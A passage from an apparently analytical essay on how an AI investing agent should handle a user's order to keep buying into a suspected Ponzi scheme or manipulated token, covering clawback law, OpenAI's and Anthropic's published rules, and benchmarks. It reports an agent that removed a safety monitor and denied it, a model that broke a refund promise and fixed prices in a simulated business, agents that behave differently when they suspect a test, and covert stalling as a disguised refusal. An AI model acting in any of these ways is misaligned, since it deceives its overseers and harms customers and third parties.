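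The lawsuits are still going on. In March 2026 the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which had received Madoff money indirectly, agreed to pay $75.5 million to settle a suit that originally sought $300 million (Madoff Trustee, *Motion for Entry of Order*, 2026). A month later, Picard was still seeking billions from more than two dozen others, and the court had not yet decided how he should trace the money (Archer, *Judge Holds Off Hearing On Madoff Cash Tracing Methods*, 2026).

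### Does the agent's warning count as notice?

If the agent logged its warning and the buyer's reply, a trustee would have a dated record of what the buyer knew, in his own words. The buyer could hardly claim he didn't know about the complaint.

A vague warning gives the trustee weaker evidence against the buyer. If the agent wrote only that "this asset carries elevated risk", the buyer could fairly say that he had learned no suspicious facts. An unopened message also weakens the trustee's case, because the first step of the Second Circuit's test is to establish what the investor actually knew. But a buyer who tells the agent to stop sending him bad news about the product could lose the defence even under Rakoff's more lenient test, because he is deliberately avoiding the facts.

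The buyer's position is less clear if the agent reads the analyst's report and doesn't mention it. For human agents, section 5.03 of the Restatement of Agency treats the principal as having notice of what the agent knows or has reason to know, if it is material to the agent's duties. The rule has exceptions, such as when the agent is working against the principal or owes someone else a duty to keep the fact secret. The general rule seems to cover a broker who manages the buyer's investment and learns that it may be a fraud. The buyer could then have notice without being told, though he could argue that the good-faith test depends on his own knowledge.

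The Restatement doesn't treat software as an agent, so section 5.03 doesn't apply directly to an AI system. I know of no decision on whether a court would attribute what an AI agent has read to its user. A trustee could argue that someone who hands his investing over to software shouldn't be better off than someone who hires a broker. The buyer could reply that a model may have read thousands of accusations against thousands of companies, more than anyone could investigate. A court might compromise by counting only what the agent found while working on the buyer's account. Until a court decides, an agent that doesn't tell its user what it has read may expose him to a legal risk he doesn't know about.

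Logs can help the buyer too, since he has to prove his good faith. A record showing that he asked the agent to check the auditor and the custodian, and that it found nothing wrong, would be useful evidence. So would an accurate list of deposits and withdrawals. Aaron Blecker, one of Madoff's customers, disputed receiving certain sums marked "PW", for profit withdrawal, on his statements. He had no convincing evidence that the statements were wrong, and the courts counted the withdrawals against him.

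### What clawback doesn't reach

Section 546(e) of the Bankruptcy Code protects many payments made under securities contracts through brokers, banks and similar firms, because Congress wanted to keep bankruptcies from undoing settled trades across the financial system. This safe harbour does not apply to the federal claim of actual fraud, which has a two-year limit. In Madoff's case, a 2014 appeals ruling applied the safe harbour to customers' withdrawals, which largely confined Picard to the last two years before the collapse. The jury's award against RAR covers exactly those two years.

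The safe harbour also defeated the Fairfield funds' liquidators, who had filed about 300 actions in the United States over the $6 billion paid to departing investors. Their remaining claims relied on British Virgin Islands law, under which they argued that the investors held the money in trust for the funds. In August 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out those claims too, a decision that Jones Day's *Breaking New Ground* (2025) calls groundbreaking. The court concluded that section 546(e) stops a trustee from cancelling a protected payment "through either a statutory or a common-law claim", as quoted by the bankruptcy news service Octus. The exception for actual fraud didn't apply.

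Five former bankruptcy judges supported the liquidators' petition to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Fairfield Sentry Ltd. v. Citibank NA London* (2026). The court refused to hear the case in October 2026, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Madoff Feeder Funds' Clawback Appeal*.

The safe harbour gives the buyer little reassurance. It doesn't block the two-year claim for actual fraud, which is the claim he should worry about. It limits trustees in bankruptcy, so it may not apply to a receiver who sues under state law without a bankruptcy. And a scheme that takes deposits in a crypto wallet may not involve the kinds of firms and contracts that section 546(e) covers.

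Clawback generally doesn't reach the profits of a pump-and-dump. If the buyer sells his tokens on a market for $130,000, the money comes from whoever bought them, not from a failed company that owed it to its creditors. Even if the company behind the token goes bankrupt, it never paid him anything that could be clawed back. The authorities can seek orders that make manipulators give up their gains, or forfeiture of the proceeds of crime, but these remedies mainly threaten the insiders and anyone who helped them. A buyer who knew about the pump but took no part in it would probably keep his profit.

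The law may require a Ponzi investor who gets out in time to give everything back, but it usually doesn't require this of a token buyer who does the same, although both have left the loss with somebody else.

### Is it fair to take money back from innocent investors?

An honest net winner has done nothing wrong, yet he may be sued years after spending the money on his mother's care or his children's education. The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall criticised such suits in *Righting Others' Wrongs* (2012). Her moral complaint, as the title suggests, is that innocent people have to put right what somebody else did. Her legal argument, as Menashi summarises it, is that section 548 exists to stop a debtor from hiding his assets, usually for his own benefit, and was never meant to spread losses evenly among his creditors.

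The best reply is that the profit came out of other victims' savings. If an honest winner keeps his $18,000, people who were just as honest lose $18,000 more, only because they joined later or trusted the operators for longer. They deserve sympathy too, and he has already recovered all of his own money.

That argument justifies taking back profits, but it would also justify taking back much of the principal that honest investors withdrew. Suppose two people each invest $100,000. One withdraws all of it six months before the collapse, and the other withdraws nothing and gets $30,000. Sharing the loss equally would leave each with $65,000, but American law doesn't make the first investor return $35,000 if they acted in good faith. The present rule is a compromise between treating investors equally and letting honest people rely on money they have received.

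Sepinwall's complaint has much less force for an investor who had been warned, because he could see that the money might belong to other people and took it anyway. The main worry in his case is that too little warning might count as "notice". An investor who once read a nasty blog post shouldn't lose everything because the post turned out to be right, but he could if a court applied the second step of the test loosely.

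### A reason to warn, or a reason to refuse?

Clawback is a risk to the buyer himself, so it would be paternalistic for the agent to refuse to buy because of it. If the buyer understands and accepts the risk, it gives the agent no further reason to refuse.

Clawback risk is a very good reason to warn the buyer properly. If he hears only that the investment may be a fraud, he won't learn that he may have to return withdrawals he makes from now on, including money he paid in, or that a trustee could sue him years later. He also needs to know that the risk remains if he stops buying, and that he should see a lawyer before making a large withdrawal.

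Warning the buyer weakens his legal position, so an agent that cared only about his clawback risk might keep quiet. But the buyer would then go on paying into a suspected fraud without knowing it, and a human agent normally has a duty to pass on facts like these. Silence also might not protect him, because a court could decide that the agent's knowledge was his.

Warning him can also help other investors, even if he ignores it. In the worked example, an investor in good faith returns $18,000 to the pool. An investor who had notice returns $130,000 and receives $33,600 on her claim, which leaves $96,400 for everyone else. The others therefore get $78,400 more, and having had notice costs her the same amount, before legal costs.

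Clawback doesn't undo the harm the purchases cause, though. A trustee can recover what the buyer received from the scheme, but can't make him pay for the extra time his money gave the operators to recruit new victims. If he keeps buying and never withdraws anything, he owes those victims nothing under clawback law.

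## What do AI agents' rules say about such an order, and how do agents behave?

The law usually leaves a firm free to place the thirteenth order or, if its contract allows, to turn it down. An AI agent's choice depends largely on how its developer trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both use these descriptions in training.

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), the company announced a version built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and introduced the present one in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026).

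### When only the buyer can lose

Suppose the insiders in a pump-and-dump have sold out and the buyer still wants to buy $1,000 of the token every month. His purchases can hurt hardly anyone else. Both companies want their models to warn him and then, in most cases, do as he asks.

The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main passage on this in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants would be "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should consider how the user might react to facts he has overlooked, and it may raise them. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might come to regret. But the model shouldn't treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people they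 are being idiots and then let them go ahead. So the agent can ask the buyer to look at the analyst's figures again, but its prediction that he will be sorry by the summer doesn't cancel his order.

Anthropic's rules lead to much the same result. When someone wants help with a lawful activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy. This weighing leaves Claude slightly more room to hold back when a buyer seems confused or desperate.

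### When other people may lose

The Model Spec's guidance conflicts when other investors are involved. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes minimising harm as including the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care as including the circumstances of the people affected. Losses to later investors are a foreseeable consequence of paying into a Ponzi scheme.

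However, the document also ranks instructions, and users can override most of its rules. Nobody can override the top rules, which OpenAI calls "root". OpenAI's own adjustable rules come next, followed by the instructions of the developer (the business that builds a product on the model), the user's instructions, and weak defaults. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

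In October, as Mowshowitz notes with regret, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level to the user level. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, so if other investors' losses count as a side effect, the buyer could tell the agent that he accepts them. The agent would then need some other ground in the Model Spec for refusing.

The root rules cover breaking the law, so an agent should refuse a buyer who says he is propping up a small stock's price until he can sell his shares. That ground doesn't apply to a buyer who merely thinks the regulator is wrong, because his order is lawful.

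*Our approach to the Model Spec* gives OpenAI's argument for keeping the firm limits few. OpenAI wants models to follow the ranked instructions "even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case". If it trained them to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a reasonable worry about a company with so many users. But a default of complying also affects the people who pay into a fraud after the buyer, and they never chose OpenAI's defaults either.

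Anthropic leaves Claude more discretion. Claude should weigh factors including how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they have consented to the risk, and how directly Claude would contribute. Several of these count against a Ponzi deposit, because the money goes straight to the operators, is hard to recover, and harms recruits who have not consented to the risk. In its favour, each person may lose only cents.

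In the constitution's example from finance, an adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions, though both may have done wrong. So the buyer's order reduces the agent's responsibility without removing it. The client bears the loss in that example, so it doesn't settle what the adviser owes to third parties. Elsewhere, Anthropic lists not harming or deceiving third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional.

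Anthropic also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the best policy for all of them. This suits the order "carry on buying", since all three kinds of buyer send it. An agent that can't tell them apart might do best to ask why they are buying, and to refuse only those who admit to propping up the price.

A plausible reading of the two documents gives these results:

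| The order | Under the Model Spec | Under Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a token after the insiders have sold out | Warn, then buy | Warn, then buy |
| Buy a heavily traded stock during a pump | Warn, then buy | Probably warn, then buy |
| Pay into a suspected Ponzi scheme; he disbelieves the evidence | Probably warn, then buy | Could go either way |
| Pay into a suspected Ponzi scheme; he expects to get out first | Could go either way | Probably decline |
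| Buy a small stock to hold its price up until he can sell | Decline | Decline |

The companies rely on judgment for the uncertain entries. OpenAI wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", but Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new examples is that their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

Neither company sets a probability at which an agent should treat a suspected fraud as a fraud. Claude's rules list likelihood as one factor among several, without weighting them. An agent could therefore refuse at the 13 per cent threshold from the earlier Ponzi example, or refuse only after a court judgment, and it would be hard to call either a breach of the rules.

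### Refusing openly, and who else can set the rules

Both documents are clearer about how to refuse. Anthropic asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but "it should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping", and it shouldn't quietly do a worse job while implying it is doing its best. OpenAI's honesty value covers what the model does as well as what it knows. An agent that invented a technical fault on the first of every month to avoid buying would break both sets of rules.

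I would ask the agent to give its reason for refusing, which is more than Anthropic asks. A buyer who hears only "I won't place this order" can't correct the agent if it has confused two companies with similar names.

The broker can decide many of these cases in advance, so they may never depend on the model's judgment. OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users', so a broker that builds its agent on GPT can forbid purchases of anything a regulator has called a fraud, and the buyer can't lift the ban by insisting. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has also added a note that GPT shouldn't get round a prohibition by delegating the task, for instance by passing the order to a less restricted agent. Anthropic likewise lets businesses restrict what Claude does for their customers.

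### Do models behave as the documents describe?

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models sometimes don't follow their rules. OpenAI conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, as Constantin reports. A week earlier, it had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic makes a similar admission in *Claude's Constitution* and promises to report where its models differ from what the document describes.

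*SpecEval* (2025) measured the gap between developers' published rules and their models' behaviour. It generated prompts to test more than 100 statements from those rules and used the developers' own models to judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers, compliance differed by up to 20 per cent. A model can evidently break a rule that its developer's own model recognises when acting as judge.

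An older test, the 2024 AgentHarm benchmark, gave models 110 plainly malicious tasks to carry out with software tools, some of them frauds. GPT-4o refused about half, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85 per cent and Mistral Large 2 almost none. Those models are long out of date, and the requests were much easier to judge than the buyer's. The order for the thirteenth purchase looks just like the order for the third, whereas someone who asks for help running a fraud has revealed his purpose.

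A simulated business comes closer, because the agent has to choose between its client and outsiders. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had promised a customer a refund and then not paid it. In a version with rival machines, it organised price-fixing. The instructions practically invited this, so the result is better evidence of how a model interprets "whatever it takes" than of how it would interpret a modest monthly order. Still, the model cheated people out of small sums for the business without being told to cheat.

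An agent must also recognise the fraud. The *Fraud-R1* benchmark (2025) tested 15 models on 8,564 cases of fraud and phishing, including fake jobs and online relationships. Over several rounds, the fraudster built credibility, created urgency and then appealed to emotion. Models did worse when playing a person's role than when acting as an assistant. The pressure in these tests came from the fraudster, whereas in the running example it comes from the client, whom the model has good reason to please.

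### An experiment that would fit the case

A direct test would give a model a brokerage account, a $1,000 monthly instruction and a year of purchases, then show it the analyst's report and have the user tell it to carry on. The experimenters could vary three things:

1. The evidence, from an anonymous rumour to a guilty plea.
2. The asset: a Ponzi scheme, a thinly traded token, or a heavily traded stock.
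3. The user's reason: disbelief, a plan to sell in time, or a wish to prop up the price.

Four levels of evidence bring the number of combinations to 36. Running each combination 200 times takes 7,200 runs and would measure each refusal rate to within about seven percentage points.

Two further comparisons would reveal the model's reason. In one, the earlier test for a pretext, the insiders have already sold all their holdings. In the other, the product is legitimate and the accuser has lied, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing every order. The experimenters should record which orders the model actually places, because it might promise to buy and then stall, or express grave concern and buy anyway.

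Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. OpenAI now has a root-level rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when there are signs of a simulation, but an experimenter can't assume that training has made GPT follow it.

### If thousands of agents comply

The buyer's $1,000 looks trivial partly because we have considered it alone. Anthropic points out that every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers learned in training), so the copies tend to make the same choices and mistakes. If one copy places the order, thousands of others probably will too.

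Take the Ponzi scheme that loses $100,000 a day, and give it $6 million in cash. Without the agents it lasts 60 days. Each agent that goes on paying $1,000 a month adds about $33 a day, so with *n* agents the scheme lasts

$6,000,000/($100,000 − *n* × $33.33) days.

| Agents still buying | Daily shortfall | Days until the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 60 |
| 1,500 | $50,000 | 120 |
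| 2,400 | $20,000 | 300 |
| 2,700 | $10,000 | 600 |
| 3,000 | $0 | never |

The first 1,500 agents add 60 days to the scheme's life, and the next 1,200 add another 480. One agent's standing instruction keeps the scheme going about half an hour longer if no other agents comply, but two days longer if 2,700 others already do. A real scheme would still collapse eventually, because payouts would grow until even 3,000 agents couldn't cover them. But a developer that sets one policy for all its agents can affect how long the scheme lasts, which matters much more than whether a single customer may waste $1,000.

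Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026), in *WolfSociety*, simulated a related problem: how many harmful agents it takes to wreck a market. Between 100 and 2,000 agents exchanged messages and traded in one market for 30 simulated days. The ordinary agents had different temperaments, such as cautious, trend-following or aggressive. The harmful ones ran a pump-and-dump, spreading promotion and trading on it. On each day the simulation scored how far the harmful messages had spread (*q*), how distorted the price was (*d*) and how hard it had become to trade (*L*), then combined them:

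severity = min(*q*/0.55, max(*d*/0.21, *L*/0.85)).

The market counted as collapsed if severity reached 1 on any day. Severity is the smaller of the formula's two parts, so it could reach 1 only if the promotion spread widely and the market was also in serious trouble.

With 100 agents, the chance of collapse reached 50 per cent when 4.7 per cent of them, about 5 agents, were harmful. With 2,000, it took a smaller share, 2.2 per cent, but more agents, about 44. On the fitted curve, doubling the population raises the number of harmful agents needed by about 71 per cent. Where Zhang and colleagues could measure it, the chance of collapse went from 10 to 90 per cent as the harmful share rose by only 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points.

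Doubling each agent's contacts lowered the threshold by 1.7 points, but making agents follow their contacts more closely hardly changed it. In this market, then, the number of agents who heard the promotion mattered more than how easily each was swayed.

These percentages are specific to the simulation, because Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-offs themselves and most of the agents followed fixed rules, with language models controlling only a few. The direction of change was the same with five other language models. It was also the same with no language models at all, but that test had fewer runs, and the trend was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

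The buyer's agent is more like the simulation's ordinary agents, whose trades turn a promotion into a price rise, than the harmful 2.2 per cent. The harmful agents set out to manipulate the market and recruited others by message, whereas the buyer's agent promotes nothing and advised against the purchase. A thousand such agents could push up a price, but they would send no messages, so they couldn't produce a collapse as Zhang and colleagues define it unless somebody else did the promoting. A developer would want to know what would happen if the ordinary agents read a regulator's complaint and stopped buying, but the simulation doesn't show this.

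### Purchases that nobody can undo

An agent that pays by bank transfer has some chance of correcting a mistake, since a bank can halt a suspicious payment or try to recall it. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that cryptocurrency mostly removes that chance. A blockchain is a shared record held on many computers. Once enough of them accept a transaction, nobody can alter or erase it, and there is no bank to freeze the account.

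The same goes for many smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain and pay it out automatically. If the fraud is a smart contract, it can keep accepting deposits after a court has ruled against it. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that starts such a scheme unasked because its owner told it to increase his holdings however it saw fit.

There are exceptions. Exchanges and companies that hold crypto for customers can block a customer, and some issuers of stablecoins, tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze those tokens. The buyer's agent may be able to get help from them if it acts quickly, but fraudsters can choose services with weak controls or mix their takings with other people's money to hide the trail.

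Agents make expensive mistakes. Marino and Juels describe one, Lobstar Wilde, that tried to tip someone about $100 in crypto and sent tokens worth $450,000. They also cite research that people are more willing to act unethically through an agent. A buyer who wants to prop up a token might hesitate if he had to place each order himself.

The buyer can't reverse a crypto deposit in a Ponzi scheme, so anything the agent does about the thirteenth purchase has to happen before the first of the month.

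### Five responses, from mildest to strongest

An agent can usually start with the mildest response and move on only if that fails.

1. Explain. The agent sets out the evidence, what the buyer may lose and what others may lose, and mentions that his withdrawals may now be open to clawback. This takes a few minutes of his time. Repeated every month in the same words it becomes something he skips, so the agent should lead with whatever is new. An explanation also prevents no harm if he reads it and changes nothing.

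2. Ask for fresh confirmation. The agent stops treating last year's instruction as enough and buys only if he approves this month's order. OpenAI already wants GPT to check when it expects that a user might not endorse a request on reflection. Some buyers will forget to reply. If one in five does, then on the figures used earlier (a 70 per cent chance of fraud, $1,000 of harm to others and a $150 profit if the product is honest), each request prevents $140 of expected harm and costs the buyer $9 of expected profit. The bigger danger is that he learns to press "yes" without reading.

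3. Pause with notice. The agent tells him it will hold the order until a stated date, ideally one when something should become clearer, such as the operators' reply to the complaint. A token's price may move against him in the meantime, and he is entitled to be annoyed. If nothing happens during the pause, it has only postponed the harm. An agent that renews the pause each time is refusing without admitting it.

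4. Decline openly. The agent gives him notice and its actual reason, as described earlier, and leaves him free to buy elsewhere. This may cost him a good investment if the agent is wrong about the fraud, and it may cost the agent his trust even if it is right. It suits the buyer who wants to keep a fraud going.

5. Hand back control. If he wants the purchases to continue and the agent won't make them, it gives him whatever he needs to manage without it: passwords or keys, a list of holdings, and a note of every order still scheduled. The last item is easy to forget. A recurring order stored on the broker's system would otherwise go on buying after the agent had left, with nobody watching. Handing over costs him the agent's help with everything else, including getting his money out. It can also be risky in crypto, where someone unused to running his own wallet may send his savings to the wrong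 address and have no way to get them back.
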